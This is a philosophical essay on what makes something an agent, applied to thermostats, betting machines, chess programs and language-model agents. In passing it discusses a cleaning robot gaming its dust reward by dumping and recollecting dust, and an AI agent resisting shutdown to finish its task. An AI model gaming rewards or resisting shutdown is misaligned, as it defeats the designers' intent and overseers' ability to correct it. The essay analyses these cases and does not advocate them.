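On the most widely accepted theory, moving to the second table is an action if a belief and a desire rationalise it and also cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson set out the core of this theory in 1963. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. The belief and the desire rationalise the visit, meaning they show what Larry saw in it. But Larry may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, and that pair would rationalise the visit equally well. Davidson argued that if Larry went for the haircut, the only good explanation of the difference between the two pairs is that the first caused him to go.

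Some earlier philosophers held that reasons cannot be causes, because an action and the desire behind it are logically connected. A driver intentionally signals a turn only if she wants or intends to signal one. The usual answer is that logically connected things can still be cause and effect. Sun exposure causes sunburn, for example, even though a burn counts as sunburn only if sun exposure caused it.

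The machine at the two tables fits the theory if its forecasts are beliefs and its rule for choosing is a desire. Davidson would have denied that the forecasts are beliefs, since he thought belief requires language. One could also deny that the rule is a desire. Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, a simpler mechanism that doesn't represent any outcome, can sometimes explain behaviour as well as a desire can. The thermostat probably has a drive at most, but the betting machine calculates the value of particular outcomes.

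Davidson himself pointed out a serious problem with the phrase "in the right way". In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and knows that he could do it by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the very movement they gave him a reason to make, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

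A machine's forecast and goal can also cause its bet in the wrong way. For example, the calculation in favour of heads might make the processor run hot, and the heat might bend a metal strip that presses the button for heads. The forecast and goal would then have caused the bet they support, but the machine would not have chosen it in any useful sense. A popular solution requires the movement to be sensitive to the agent's reasons and to new information. The climber's hands would have slipped even if he had noticed a safety latch on the rope, and the hot strip would have pressed the same button even if the calculation had favoured tails. This condition is easier to check in a program than in a climber, because an engineer can restore the machine's state, change the totals and see whether the bet changes.

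Harry Frankfurt's proposal was slightly different: what matters is guidance during the action, not what came before it. Neither proposal deals with every case. Davidson also described a man who shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man controlled his shot, but one suggestion is that he didn't kill intentionally because the death didn't follow his plan. Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution, and Davidson doubted that anyone would find one. A few philosophers conclude that the agent, and not any state of the agent, must cause an action.

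### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe held that an action is intentional if a certain question "Why?", which asks for a reason, applies to it. Suppose a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is working a pump. Asked why again, he says he is pumping water into a house, because the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people inside. Each answer gives a larger description of what he is doing, and together the answers show which parts are means to which ends. If he says he had no idea he was pumping water, then he was not pumping it intentionally. Anscombe also thought that he knows what he is doing without watching himself, as you know what you are writing on a board without reading it.

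This explains what the climber lacked, since "I'm getting rid of him" was not his answer to any question. But the demand for knowledge may be too strong. Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on a pad to make ten carbon copies but doubts that the tenth is coming through. If it is, he seems to be making ten copies intentionally without knowing it.

The betting machine has no answer to "Why?". A language model run as an agent will always produce one, but it may make it up afterwards. People can do the same. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which participants gave reasons that could not have been their real ones. Anscombe's account also requires the agent's understanding of what it is doing to organise the action as it happens. A model that writes a plan and then works through it comes closer to this, because if a later step doesn't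 match the plan, the mistake is in what the model did.

Michael Bratman objects that the simple version of Davidson's theory leaves out plans. You can want clean teeth for years, and believe that getting them requires a trip to the dentist, without going. According to Bratman, you lack an intention, which is neither a belief nor a desire. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone has to choose between holidays in Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach and finds them equally attractive. Forming an intention to go to Daytona Beach settles the choice without making Daytona Beach seem any better. The person can then make further plans based on that intention, such as booking a hotel. This works only if the intention is fairly stable, since there is no point in booking a hotel if you expect to change your mind tomorrow.

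Bratman's argument depends on people having limited time to think. The betting machine can redo its whole calculation before every bet, so it needs an intention only in the rare case of a tie. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) questions the account even for more complex agents. It argues that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the outcomes of its choices, casts doubt on Bratman's claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it turns the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. At the two tables, for example, the machine uses a single sum to compare the value of the second bet with the cost of getting there, without first fixing the end and then looking for the means. Intentions of Bratman's kind are probably necessary for long projects by creatures like us, but not for agency in general.

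### Lower and higher bars

Computer scientists needed a definition that applies to machines, and the best-known one is very broad. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, object that if receiving input is perceiving and producing output is acting, every program is an agent. The coin counter would certainly be one. (Russell and Norvig meant the notion as a tool for analysing systems and not as a way of dividing up the world.)

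Franklin and Graesser add that an agent acts over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program is not an agent by this definition because the payslips it prints don't normally affect its later input. A thermostat is an agent, which they accept with the remark that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". The agenda can come from a designer, although some philosophers disagree.

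In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) measure two-way influence with two quantities. Plasticity is how much a system's observations influence its actions, and empowerment is how much its actions influence its later observations. Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent exactly when both are above zero. The coin counter has plasticity because tosses change its display, but it has no empowerment because the display doesn't affect the tosses.

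Two-way influence does not seem to be enough for agency without a goal. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity is identical to its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment is identical to its environment's plasticity. So if two-way influence makes a thermostat an agent, it must also make the room one, since the room's temperature and the heating influence each other. The obvious difference is that only the thermostat has a target.

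Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that having a goal depends on a particular kind of learning. He starts from Dretske's requirement that an internal state should come to control an output, through learning, because of what the state indicates. AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, meets this requirement. Training gives it internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas, and these patterns come to produce the label "panda" because of this correlation. But AlexNet doesn't pursue anything. Its labels don't affect which picture comes next, and its training wouldn't adjust for such an effect if there were one. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, which is the value an output has because of what it makes possible later.

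Reinforcement learning meets this condition. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. Suppose the machine at the two tables has learned that a bet at the second table is worth 0.80, and its estimate for moving is still 0. With γ set to 1, its first move gives −0.20 + 0.80 − 0 = +0.60. The estimate for moving goes up even though the move itself lost money.

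Butlin's condition excludes the machine that bets at a single table, because nothing it does changes its situation. It excludes a chess program whose rules and scoring formula all come from programmers, because the program plans without having learned. It even excludes a network that has learned from examples to copy a reinforcement learner's every move. This last result is hard to accept, because two machines could behave identically from now on and only one of them would be an agent. Butlin accepts it because he thinks goals depend on history in the way biological functions do. The condition also excludes language models that have learned only to predict text, because their outputs in training never affect their later inputs. But it excludes few of today's AI agents, since reinforcement learning is, as Levine says, the dominant way of training them.

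In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if it took one action or another. Levine's example of a system without this foresight is a thermostat that someone has connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. A Q-learner has a milder form of the same weakness. Suppose the machine learns that someone has replaced the second coin with a fair one. If it can work out what moving leads to, it will stay where it is, but if it has only stored the value 0.60 for moving, as a Q-learner does, it will pay to move at least once more.

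The chess program passes this test but fails Butlin's. However, Butlin (2023) later argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model have a form of agency that one may reasonably call acting for reasons.

### Profiles of agency

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* includes most of these ideas in an account of agency with five dimensions. Goal-directedness is the basic one, and a system has it to a minimal degree if it seeks out certain states and maintains them against disturbance. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without a prompt and to learn instead of relying on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help, which a person with locked-in syndrome largely lacks. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, as in Butlin's account. Intentionality is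 acting for reasons, and Dung requires more for it than Butlin does. He doubts that searching ahead is enough, and proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

Chai and Railton list seven capacities: representing the environment and the available behaviours, having goals, assigning expected values to behaviours, deciding, planning, learning from failed expectations, and doing all this without outside control. They are more interested than Dung in how these capacities work together. An agent's representations and goals produce expectations about what a behaviour will achieve, its actions test those expectations, and learning corrects them. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, has a low profile because it can't plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map and checks for dust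 also has a low profile, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are agents. They note that image classifiers are not usually considered agents, because they only predict and categorise.

A system could have all of these capacities and still undermine its own goals. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that an agent's goals must also cohere to some extent. For example, one part of the betting machine might bet a dollar on heads to make money, and another part, whose goal is to avoid risk, might then bet a dollar on tails. Although each part has calculated correctly, the bets cancel out however the coin lands, and with a five-cent fee on each bet, the machine loses ten cents a toss.

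In *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea says he wants both food and his friends' respect, so he doesn't gorge himself at a buffet. This takes coherence, which means weighing the two goals in a fairly stable way from one moment to the next. People who follow Dennett and ascribe goals based on patterns in behaviour get coherence automatically, since behaviour without it would show no pattern. Those who look for goals among a system's internal representations have to add it as a separate requirement. Coherence matters more in more sophisticated systems, because more goals and longer plans give a system more ways to undermine itself.

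Decision theory has a much stricter version of the same idea. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of a single utility function. One condition rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with such preferences would pay a little for each swap and end up with the item they started with and less money. Shea requires far less than this, and has to, because a good deal of incoherence is normal in people.

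The table applies the main criteria to the test systems and to the two betting machines. Some entries depend on how engineers built the particular system.

| System | Outputs change later inputs | Has a goal | Has learned what pays off later | Models outcomes of its acts | Lacks, of the seven capacities | Reconciles its goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin counter | No | No | No | No | Goals, expected values, decisions, planning | Has none |
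| Thermostat | Yes | Barely | No | No | Expected values, planning, learning | Has only one |
| Betting counter, one table | No | Yes | No | One step ahead | Planning | Has only one |
| Betting counter, two tables | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it learned to move by trial | Only if it stores more than a value for each move | Little, but all on a tiny scale | Has only one |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Learning | Yes, through its scoring formula |
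| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if it plans routes | Little, but most are slight | Yes, by a fixed rule about its battery |
| Language model run as an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, with reinforcement learning on long tasks | Partly | None, though its autonomy varies | Partly |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Imperfectly |

### A threshold with degrees above it

Many writers now say that agency comes in degrees. According to *Agency from a causal perspective*, a thermostat can control only its heater, while most people can take a wide range of physical and verbal actions. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) describes a symposium at which the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished minimal, intentional and rational agency. He advised people to ask which capacities matter for the question at hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents.

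There is still a good case for a minimum threshold for agency. Dung imagines a robot that selects all its movements at random. It needs nobody to start it and can affect the world, but its movements have no purpose, and more power or independence would not give them one. He concludes that a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent at all. The coin counter is not an agent for the same reason. However accurate its records have been, if someone tampers with its totals, it keeps counting from the wrong numbers and has no way to restore the right ones.

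The threshold is not sharp, because Dung attributes a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour, and helpfulness is a matter of degree. He thinks a pocket calculator has no goal, because there is no state it keeps seeking out. He also thinks a large language model trained only on text has the goal of predicting text accurately, but it is hard to see what state such a model seeks out or maintains that a calculator doesn't. The thermostat has a better claim to having a goal than either, because someone who knows its target range but nothing about its wiring can predict that the room will warm up again after a window has been open.

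Above the threshold, it often makes no sense to ask which of two systems is more of an agent. On Dung's account, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this standard, the adult human has more agency than the thermostat. The chess program looks further ahead than the vacuum cleaner, but the vacuum cleaner moves around a real room and starts work without waiting for an opponent, so neither has more agency overall.

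## Whether an agent's goals must be its own

A robot vacuum cleaner cleans the floor because its manufacturer built it to, and a thermostat keeps a room warm because someone set it to. Even if such devices pursue their goals well, one can object that the goals belong to other people, so the devices are tools and not agents. *Machine Intentions* attributes this objection to philosophical sceptics about robots, who ask how an artefact could ever act of its own accord if its design specification completely determines its purpose.

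A tool can also be an agent, however. Breeders and trainers choose most of what a guide dog does at work, and its owner relies on it much as other people rely on a cane, but hardly anyone would deny that the dog is an agent. A defender of the objection can answer that the dog also has goals that nobody assigned it, such as getting food and company, and that its trainers had to use these goals to train it, whereas the thermostat has no such goals. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on an account of what makes the wish for food the dog's own.

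### Norms from staying alive

The best-known account is *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which sets three conditions for genuine agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system sets its own boundary with its surroundings. A cell does this by making the membrane that encloses it, whereas a table, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another, and so on without end. In the good regulator theorem, an observer sets the boundary.

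Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of what it does. This is hard to define, because a system and its environment always influence each other. Energy is a poor measure, since a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. Statistical correlation doesn't help much either, because a person diving into the sea and a person falling off a cliff move in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at who changes the terms of the interaction:

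dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The third applies only for a limited time, during which the system changes some of the conditions. The diver's muscles make such a change by pushing off from the edge before gravity takes over, but the person who slips makes none.

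Normativity means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that the system itself generates. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they don't serve any goal, so they are not actions. The table shows how Barandiaran and colleagues judge five cases.

| Interaction | Individuality | Asymmetry | Norm of its own | Agent |
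|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium shows where a norm could come from without a designer. Its chemical reactions produce the membrane and catalysts that the same reactions need, and most of them would gradually stop if they were cut off from the rest. The whole network also needs food. The bacterium therefore has to do certain things to go on existing, such as changing how its flagella (the filaments that propel it) rotate so that it moves towards food and away from poison. If someone added a chemical to the water that attracted the bacterium but did not feed it, swimming towards the chemical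 would be a mistake, whatever anyone thought bacteria were for. A thermostat that lets a room fall to 5 degrees makes the householder cold but does not harm itself.

In their full definition, an agent is a network of processes that depend on and enable one another. It adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going. In *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?* (2026), the astrophysicist Adam Frank similarly describes autonomous agents as self-creating and self-maintaining. He traces the idea to the neurobiologist Francisco Varela, who contrasted it with the "logic of control", the engineer's outside view of what a thing is made of and how its parts interact.

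It is less clear that self-maintenance produces a real "ought". A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. The flame is not an agent under the definition, since it makes no adjustment when the wax runs low. It still seems to have conditions that it must meet to continue, but few people would say that it ought to meet them.

*Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology* (Svensson, 2026) rejects both notions, and *Biological agency* finds no support for the claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain organisms' agency. Barandiaran and colleagues don't rely on that claim, because they explain the bacterium's norm by its mechanisms and expect researchers to simulate and synthesise similar systems.

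### How far the conditions reach

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that their conditions don't mention being alive. The interdependent processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. The account needs this breadth to cover people, who often act against their own survival. A hunger striker's goal doesn't sustain her metabolism, but it may sustain the commitments that make up her identity.

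The same breadth makes it easier for machines to qualify. A thermostat in a remote cabin might run on a battery that works only above freezing. The heater keeps the battery warm, the battery powers the thermostat, and the thermostat controls the heater. Each process depends on another and enables another, and all stop if the cabin freezes. This arrangement seems to meet the definition as written, although an engineer planned every part of it. One could object that the parts survive the failure, so someone could restart the system in spring, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on what failure does to the system, not on who gave the system its goal.

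Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to language models and call such a model "a library-that-talks". They conclude that a model lacks individuality, because its activity doesn't produce or directly affect the model itself, and that it lacks normativity, because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. They also conclude that it partly fails the asymmetry condition, because it doesn't start and sustain its own interactions.

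This describes a bare model better than a model run as an agent. An agent's activity does affect it, because everything it does is added to a written record that shapes its next step. But the agent stays in existence because a company pays for the computers, not because of its own activity.

### Purposes that someone else imposed

Nicholas Shea, who also requires some unity among an agent's goals, accepts that AI agents and organisms both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), he argues that AI agents currently act for purposes that others impose on them, while organisms have purposes of their own. The paper summarises a longer argument that he makes in the journal *Mind & Language*.

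According to Shea, the difference is that purposes in the natural world arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", and this is absent from current AI systems. The bacterium is one way to picture such a synergy. It swims to the food that keeps it going, and swimming towards food has a point only because the bacterium has to keep itself going. The vacuum cleaner lacks this synergy because the point of its cleaning comes from the people who want a clean floor.

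Shea extends the claim to AI systems that pursue goals their designers didn't want. On this view, having an unintended goal is different from having a purpose of one's own. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward for each gram of dust it collects, and it learns to tip the dust out and collect it again. The robot invented that goal in the sense that nobody intended it, but the goal is a by-product of the reward the designers chose, and the robot gains nothing from either the dust or the reward.

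Shea says that the source of an agent's own purposes is "not organocentric", meaning that it doesn't depend on organic matter. He says that AI systems could develop in the same direction and that there are tiny hints of this already. He thinks we should recognise the possibility because we can still decide against it and instead keep building more powerful tools, with living things remaining the only source of purpose. An AI system with its own purposes would still have had designers, so Shea cannot think that having a designer rules out having purposes of one's own.

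In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane argues that a system without goals of its own has no mind. He starts from the view of the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano that every mental state is about something. He adds that perceiving or thinking about something is a task, because we are trying to pick out some aspect of the world. A task requires a goal, so he concludes that a mind requires goals. Those goals must be the mind's own, he argues, because a book's words refer to things even though the book has no goal of referring to anything.

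Cochrane accepts that AI agents form complex and unexpected sub-goals, but he argues that these have no meaning apart from the aims that people gave the agents. Similarly, a footballer's aim of running past a defender is meaningless without the larger aim of scoring, and scoring is only making a ball cross a line unless someone is playing football.

The step from being about something to being a task is doubtful, since someone who hears a clap of thunder was not trying to hear it. Cochrane replies that even passive-seeming vision becomes a task once we use it to orient ourselves, but a robot vacuum cleaner also uses bumps to orient itself. So his argument rests mostly on the word "own". He says that a system's goals are its own only if no human has to stand behind them. If the last householder died, nobody would stand behind the thermostat's target range, but it would be odd if this made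 the thermostat an agent. Independence from people therefore cannot be sufficient for agency. Cochrane seems to recognise this, since he adds that genuine agents have goals in order to promote things they care about, and that living things can generate goals because their mental activity grows out of keeping themselves alive.

### Where a goal comes from

Human goals also come from outside. We don't choose to feel hunger or to fear heights. Evolution supplied both, and parents and teachers supplied many other goals. Evolution is not a designer and had no intentions for us, but parents do have intentions for their children. A woman whose parents decided before she was born that she would be a violinist may now love playing more than anything else, and it would be strange to say that the goal is still only theirs. (Manipulation arguments concern a further question, whether planted goals take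 away freedom.) The self-maintenance account doesn't require a natural origin either, since a bacterium assembled from molecules in a laboratory would need food as much as any other.

Perhaps a machine's goal counts as its own if the machine acquired it by learning. Dretske made learning a condition of agency. Butlin reports that in 1993 Dretske declared genuine artificial intelligence impossible because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had already written about neural networks that learn. Dennett asked why learning should matter so much, when evolution or design could establish the same connection between an internal state and a behaviour. One answer is that without this condition, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin calls this answer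 simple but unsatisfying, and adds that one might instead require agents to have some independence from what their designers knew.

Learning gives a system some of that independence, but learning also requires a standard of success that the system has not learned. In Butlin's example, a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games, improved by tracking changes in the game score. Neither the bird nor DQN chose its standard of success, but the pellets feed the bird, while a high score does nothing for DQN.

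AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is a more impressive case. Chai and Railton describe how it played better as its developers removed human input and found entirely new moves. It worked out for itself how to win, but its developers had given it the goal of winning.

### The power to change a goal

Chai and Railton acknowledge that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, as when a passenger gives a driverless car a destination, though the agents are free to form sub-goals and plans. But Chai and Railton deny that having goals set by others is part of agency itself, because humans and other natural agents also revise their end goals. An agent with fixed responses needs less thought but adapts less well when circumstances change.

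People change their final goals in everyday life. For example, someone takes up running to lose weight and years later runs because she enjoys it. A driverless car that changes its route has only found another way to the same place. But changing a final goal is not enough to make the new goal the agent's own. An engineer could write a program that picks a new objective at random every Monday, and the new objective would be no more the program's own than the old one. The runner's change is different because it responds to something she came to value.

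A bacterium is the standard example of a system with a norm of its own, yet it can't reconsider anything. So the ability to revise goals doesn't separate the simplest organisms from machines. It belongs with more demanding kinds of agency, such as acting for reasons in Dung's sense.

### Whether the goal matters to the system

The objection that a machine is only a tool therefore depends on the claim that success or failure makes no difference to the machine itself. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk that develops a late idea of Dennett's, calls this missing stake "skin in the game". On this view, a system really cares about something only if it is built from parts that care about simpler things.

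The talk illustrates this with a corporation and a volunteer club. A corporation that replaces an employee goes on maximising profit, whereas the club's goals shift when it gains or loses members, because they are made up of what the members want. The club is also harder to fool. Someone could satisfy the corporation's goal by altering the numbers in a spreadsheet, but would have to deceive each member of the club separately. Similarly, anyone can satisfy the thermostat by holding a match under its sensor, but an animal's body will register in many ways that it has not eaten. The talk concludes that there may be some truth in the naive thought that machines have no minds because they are not alive, although a non-biological system could in principle be organised in the same way.

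A machine can be an agent even if nothing matters to it. The betting machine at the two tables uses its forecasts to pursue a goal, which is enough for agency in the ordinary sense, but it cannot act on its own behalf. Like the guide dog, it can be both a tool and an agent, but the dog also has something at stake.

One way to test whether an agent has a stake in its goal is to reverse the goal. If an engineer makes the betting machine try to lose money, it runs as well as before, but a mutation that made a bacterium swim away from food would soon kill it. Language models are a slightly harder case, because training gives them dispositions that a new instruction won't always override. But further training could reverse those too, and the model would keep running as long as someone paid for the electricity. This supports Shea's view of current systems.

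The objection would be weaker against a language model agent that had to earn the rent for its servers, repaired its own software, and stopped for good if the money ran out. Its choices would then determine whether it continued to exist, much as the bacterium's swimming does for the bacterium. Someone who still denied that the agent had any purpose of its own would need to name another relevant difference, such as the bacterium's continual rebuilding of its own parts. If the only remaining difference were that engineers had set the system up, the objection would again rest on the origin of its goals, and by that standard the violinist's love of playing would not be her own.

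An agent that cares about nothing may still resist being switched off, because it can't finish its task if it is off. So although *Desire homuncularism* suggests that a system with real cares is more likely to fight for its goals, resisting shutdown is weaker evidence of real cares than it seems. An experimenter could withdraw the task and see whether the agent still protects itself. If it doesn't, it was avoiding shutdown to finish the task.

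## Tests for telling agents from other devices

Withdrawing a task can show what an agent was protecting, but this assumes that the system is an agent and that we know its task. Neither is always obvious from outside. For example, a light may be blinking to warn ships about a reef or because of a loose wire.

Dennett described three strategies for predicting behaviour, which he called stances, and a chess computer illustrates all of them. From the physical stance, you predict its next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, you assume that it works as its makers intended and predict the move from its program. Most people predict an alarm clock this way, since they know when it will ring without knowing what is inside it, but the method fails if the clock is broken. From the intentional stance,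 you suppose that the computer wants to win and knows the position, work out what it ought to do, and expect it to do that. This is the only practical method for someone playing a strong program. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it has them.

Dennett accepted that a thermostat qualifies as an agent, but only just. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) explain in *Agents and Devices* why it is a borderline case. "Start heating if the temperature is below the setting" describes a reaction, and "keep the temperature near the setting" describes a goal, but neither description is much simpler than the other. Dennett also noted that little about the thermostat's states is specific to heat. With a float in place of the thermometer, the same switch could keep a water tank full. If an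 engineer gives the device more sensors and more ways to act, it will suit fewer jobs, until its behaviour makes sense only if we attribute to it beliefs about heating a house. Dennett did not think it would suddenly acquire real beliefs at any point along the way.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that agency can be real even if being an agent depends on how someone finds it useful to predict you. A picture might, for example, contain 900 dots that form black and white stripes, except that a few dots are the wrong colour. You could describe it by listing all 900 dots, or by saying "stripes" and listing the exceptions. The second description needs only nine exceptions if one dot in a hundred is wrong, but it saves nothing if half are wrong. Whether it saves anything depends on the picture, so the stripes are really there even if nobody notices them.

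Dennett thought that beliefs and goals are patterns of this kind in behaviour. In one of his examples, a woman on the telephone tells her husband that she is expecting him and his boss for dinner and asks him to buy wine. Anyone who overhears can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. Martians who knew all the physics but had no idea of beliefs and desires would miss a real pattern in the behaviour. They could make the same prediction only through an immense calculation, and the listener's success would look miraculous to them.

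This is a good answer to the claim that agency is merely a matter of opinion. But it leaves observers some choice, as Dennett admitted, because one may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions and another a complicated pattern with few. It also doesn't settle how much a description has to save before we should call something an agent. Several researchers have tried to replace this judgement with a calculation.

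### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues compare two ways of explaining what a system has done. A "device" explanation is a rule that gives an output for each input, and an "agent" explanation is a goal that the system pursues more or less competently. (They leave out the design stance.) Each kind of explanation covers many particular rules or goals, and averaging over them gives a probability for the behaviour that someone observed. If the two kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes's rule gives

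P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is its probability if the system is a device.

One test compares agent and device explanations for the path of a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanations assume that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, with some proportion of mistakes. The device explanations assume that each move depends on the previous move and whatever is in the square ahead, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of about 13 in a billion under the device explanations and about 12 in a million under the agent explanations. This makes the odds about 940 to 1 that it was an agent.

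| What the triangle did | Odds |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | More than 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would do | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the perfect route to the magenta one, because it was longer and harder to explain as a reaction to nearby squares. The method therefore distinguishes whether something is an agent from how well it performs.

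The result depends heavily on which explanations the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back for another. If agents may change their goals, the odds are about 700 trillion to 1 that the triangle is an agent. If each agent must keep the same goal, the likelihoods that Orseau and colleagues report imply odds of about a trillion to 1 that it is a device. They accept this dependence and call their definition relative, but it is worrying that an assumption about whether goals can change can reverse such an extreme result.

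### Changing what an action does

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that one cannot recognise an agent from what it actually does. The paper points out that a test that compares descriptions could classify the rock as an agent. Such a test would also reveal little about a system that made only a single yes-or-no choice, because no description could be much shorter than the choice itself.

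Under their own causal test, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. The rock fails the test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

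0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. Trying to go left now gives the better chance, 0.70. A mouse that wants the cheese and has had time to learn about the ice will switch.

A further experiment can show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter makes cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop caring about the ice, which would show that it wanted to be in the right-hand square only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, provided that, among other things, every agent always makes its best choice and can learn of each change. Real animals don't always make their best choice, so a negative result is less conclusive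 for them.

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on what we include in the system. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold and make the room colder, like Levine's thermostat with the air conditioner. Its policy has not changed, so by this test it is not an agent. But if the engineers had known when they designed the thermostat that the heater would cool, they would have made the thermostat switch it on above the target range instead of below. The thermostat and its design process together would have adapted, and Kenton and colleagues count this larger system as an agent.

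They reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually doesn't, because it no longer learns. They take this to show that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

This is true, but the larger system gives a poor reason to call the thermostat an agent. If a plumber had chosen the rock to fit the pipe, the plumber and the rock together would also pass the test, since the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, but only the plumber would be adapting. The same problem arises with simple organisms. A bacterium that keeps swimming towards a chemical that no longer leads to food fails the test on its own and passes only if we include natural selection, although Barandiaran and colleagues count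 bacteria as agents.

Some systems with fixed rules pass without any help from their makers. If someone tells a language model run as an agent that the command for deleting files now copies them, it may well choose a different command. Its weights haven't changed, but its behaviour depends on information about what its actions do. The betting machine at the two tables passes if it can work out where a move leads, but a Q-learner passes only while it is still learning.

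### Scoring goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes or no answer and requires someone to sort the variables in advance into events, such as the mouse's move, and the mechanisms behind them, such as the slipperiness of the ice. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) return to Dennett's idea and score a system on how much better you can predict it by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

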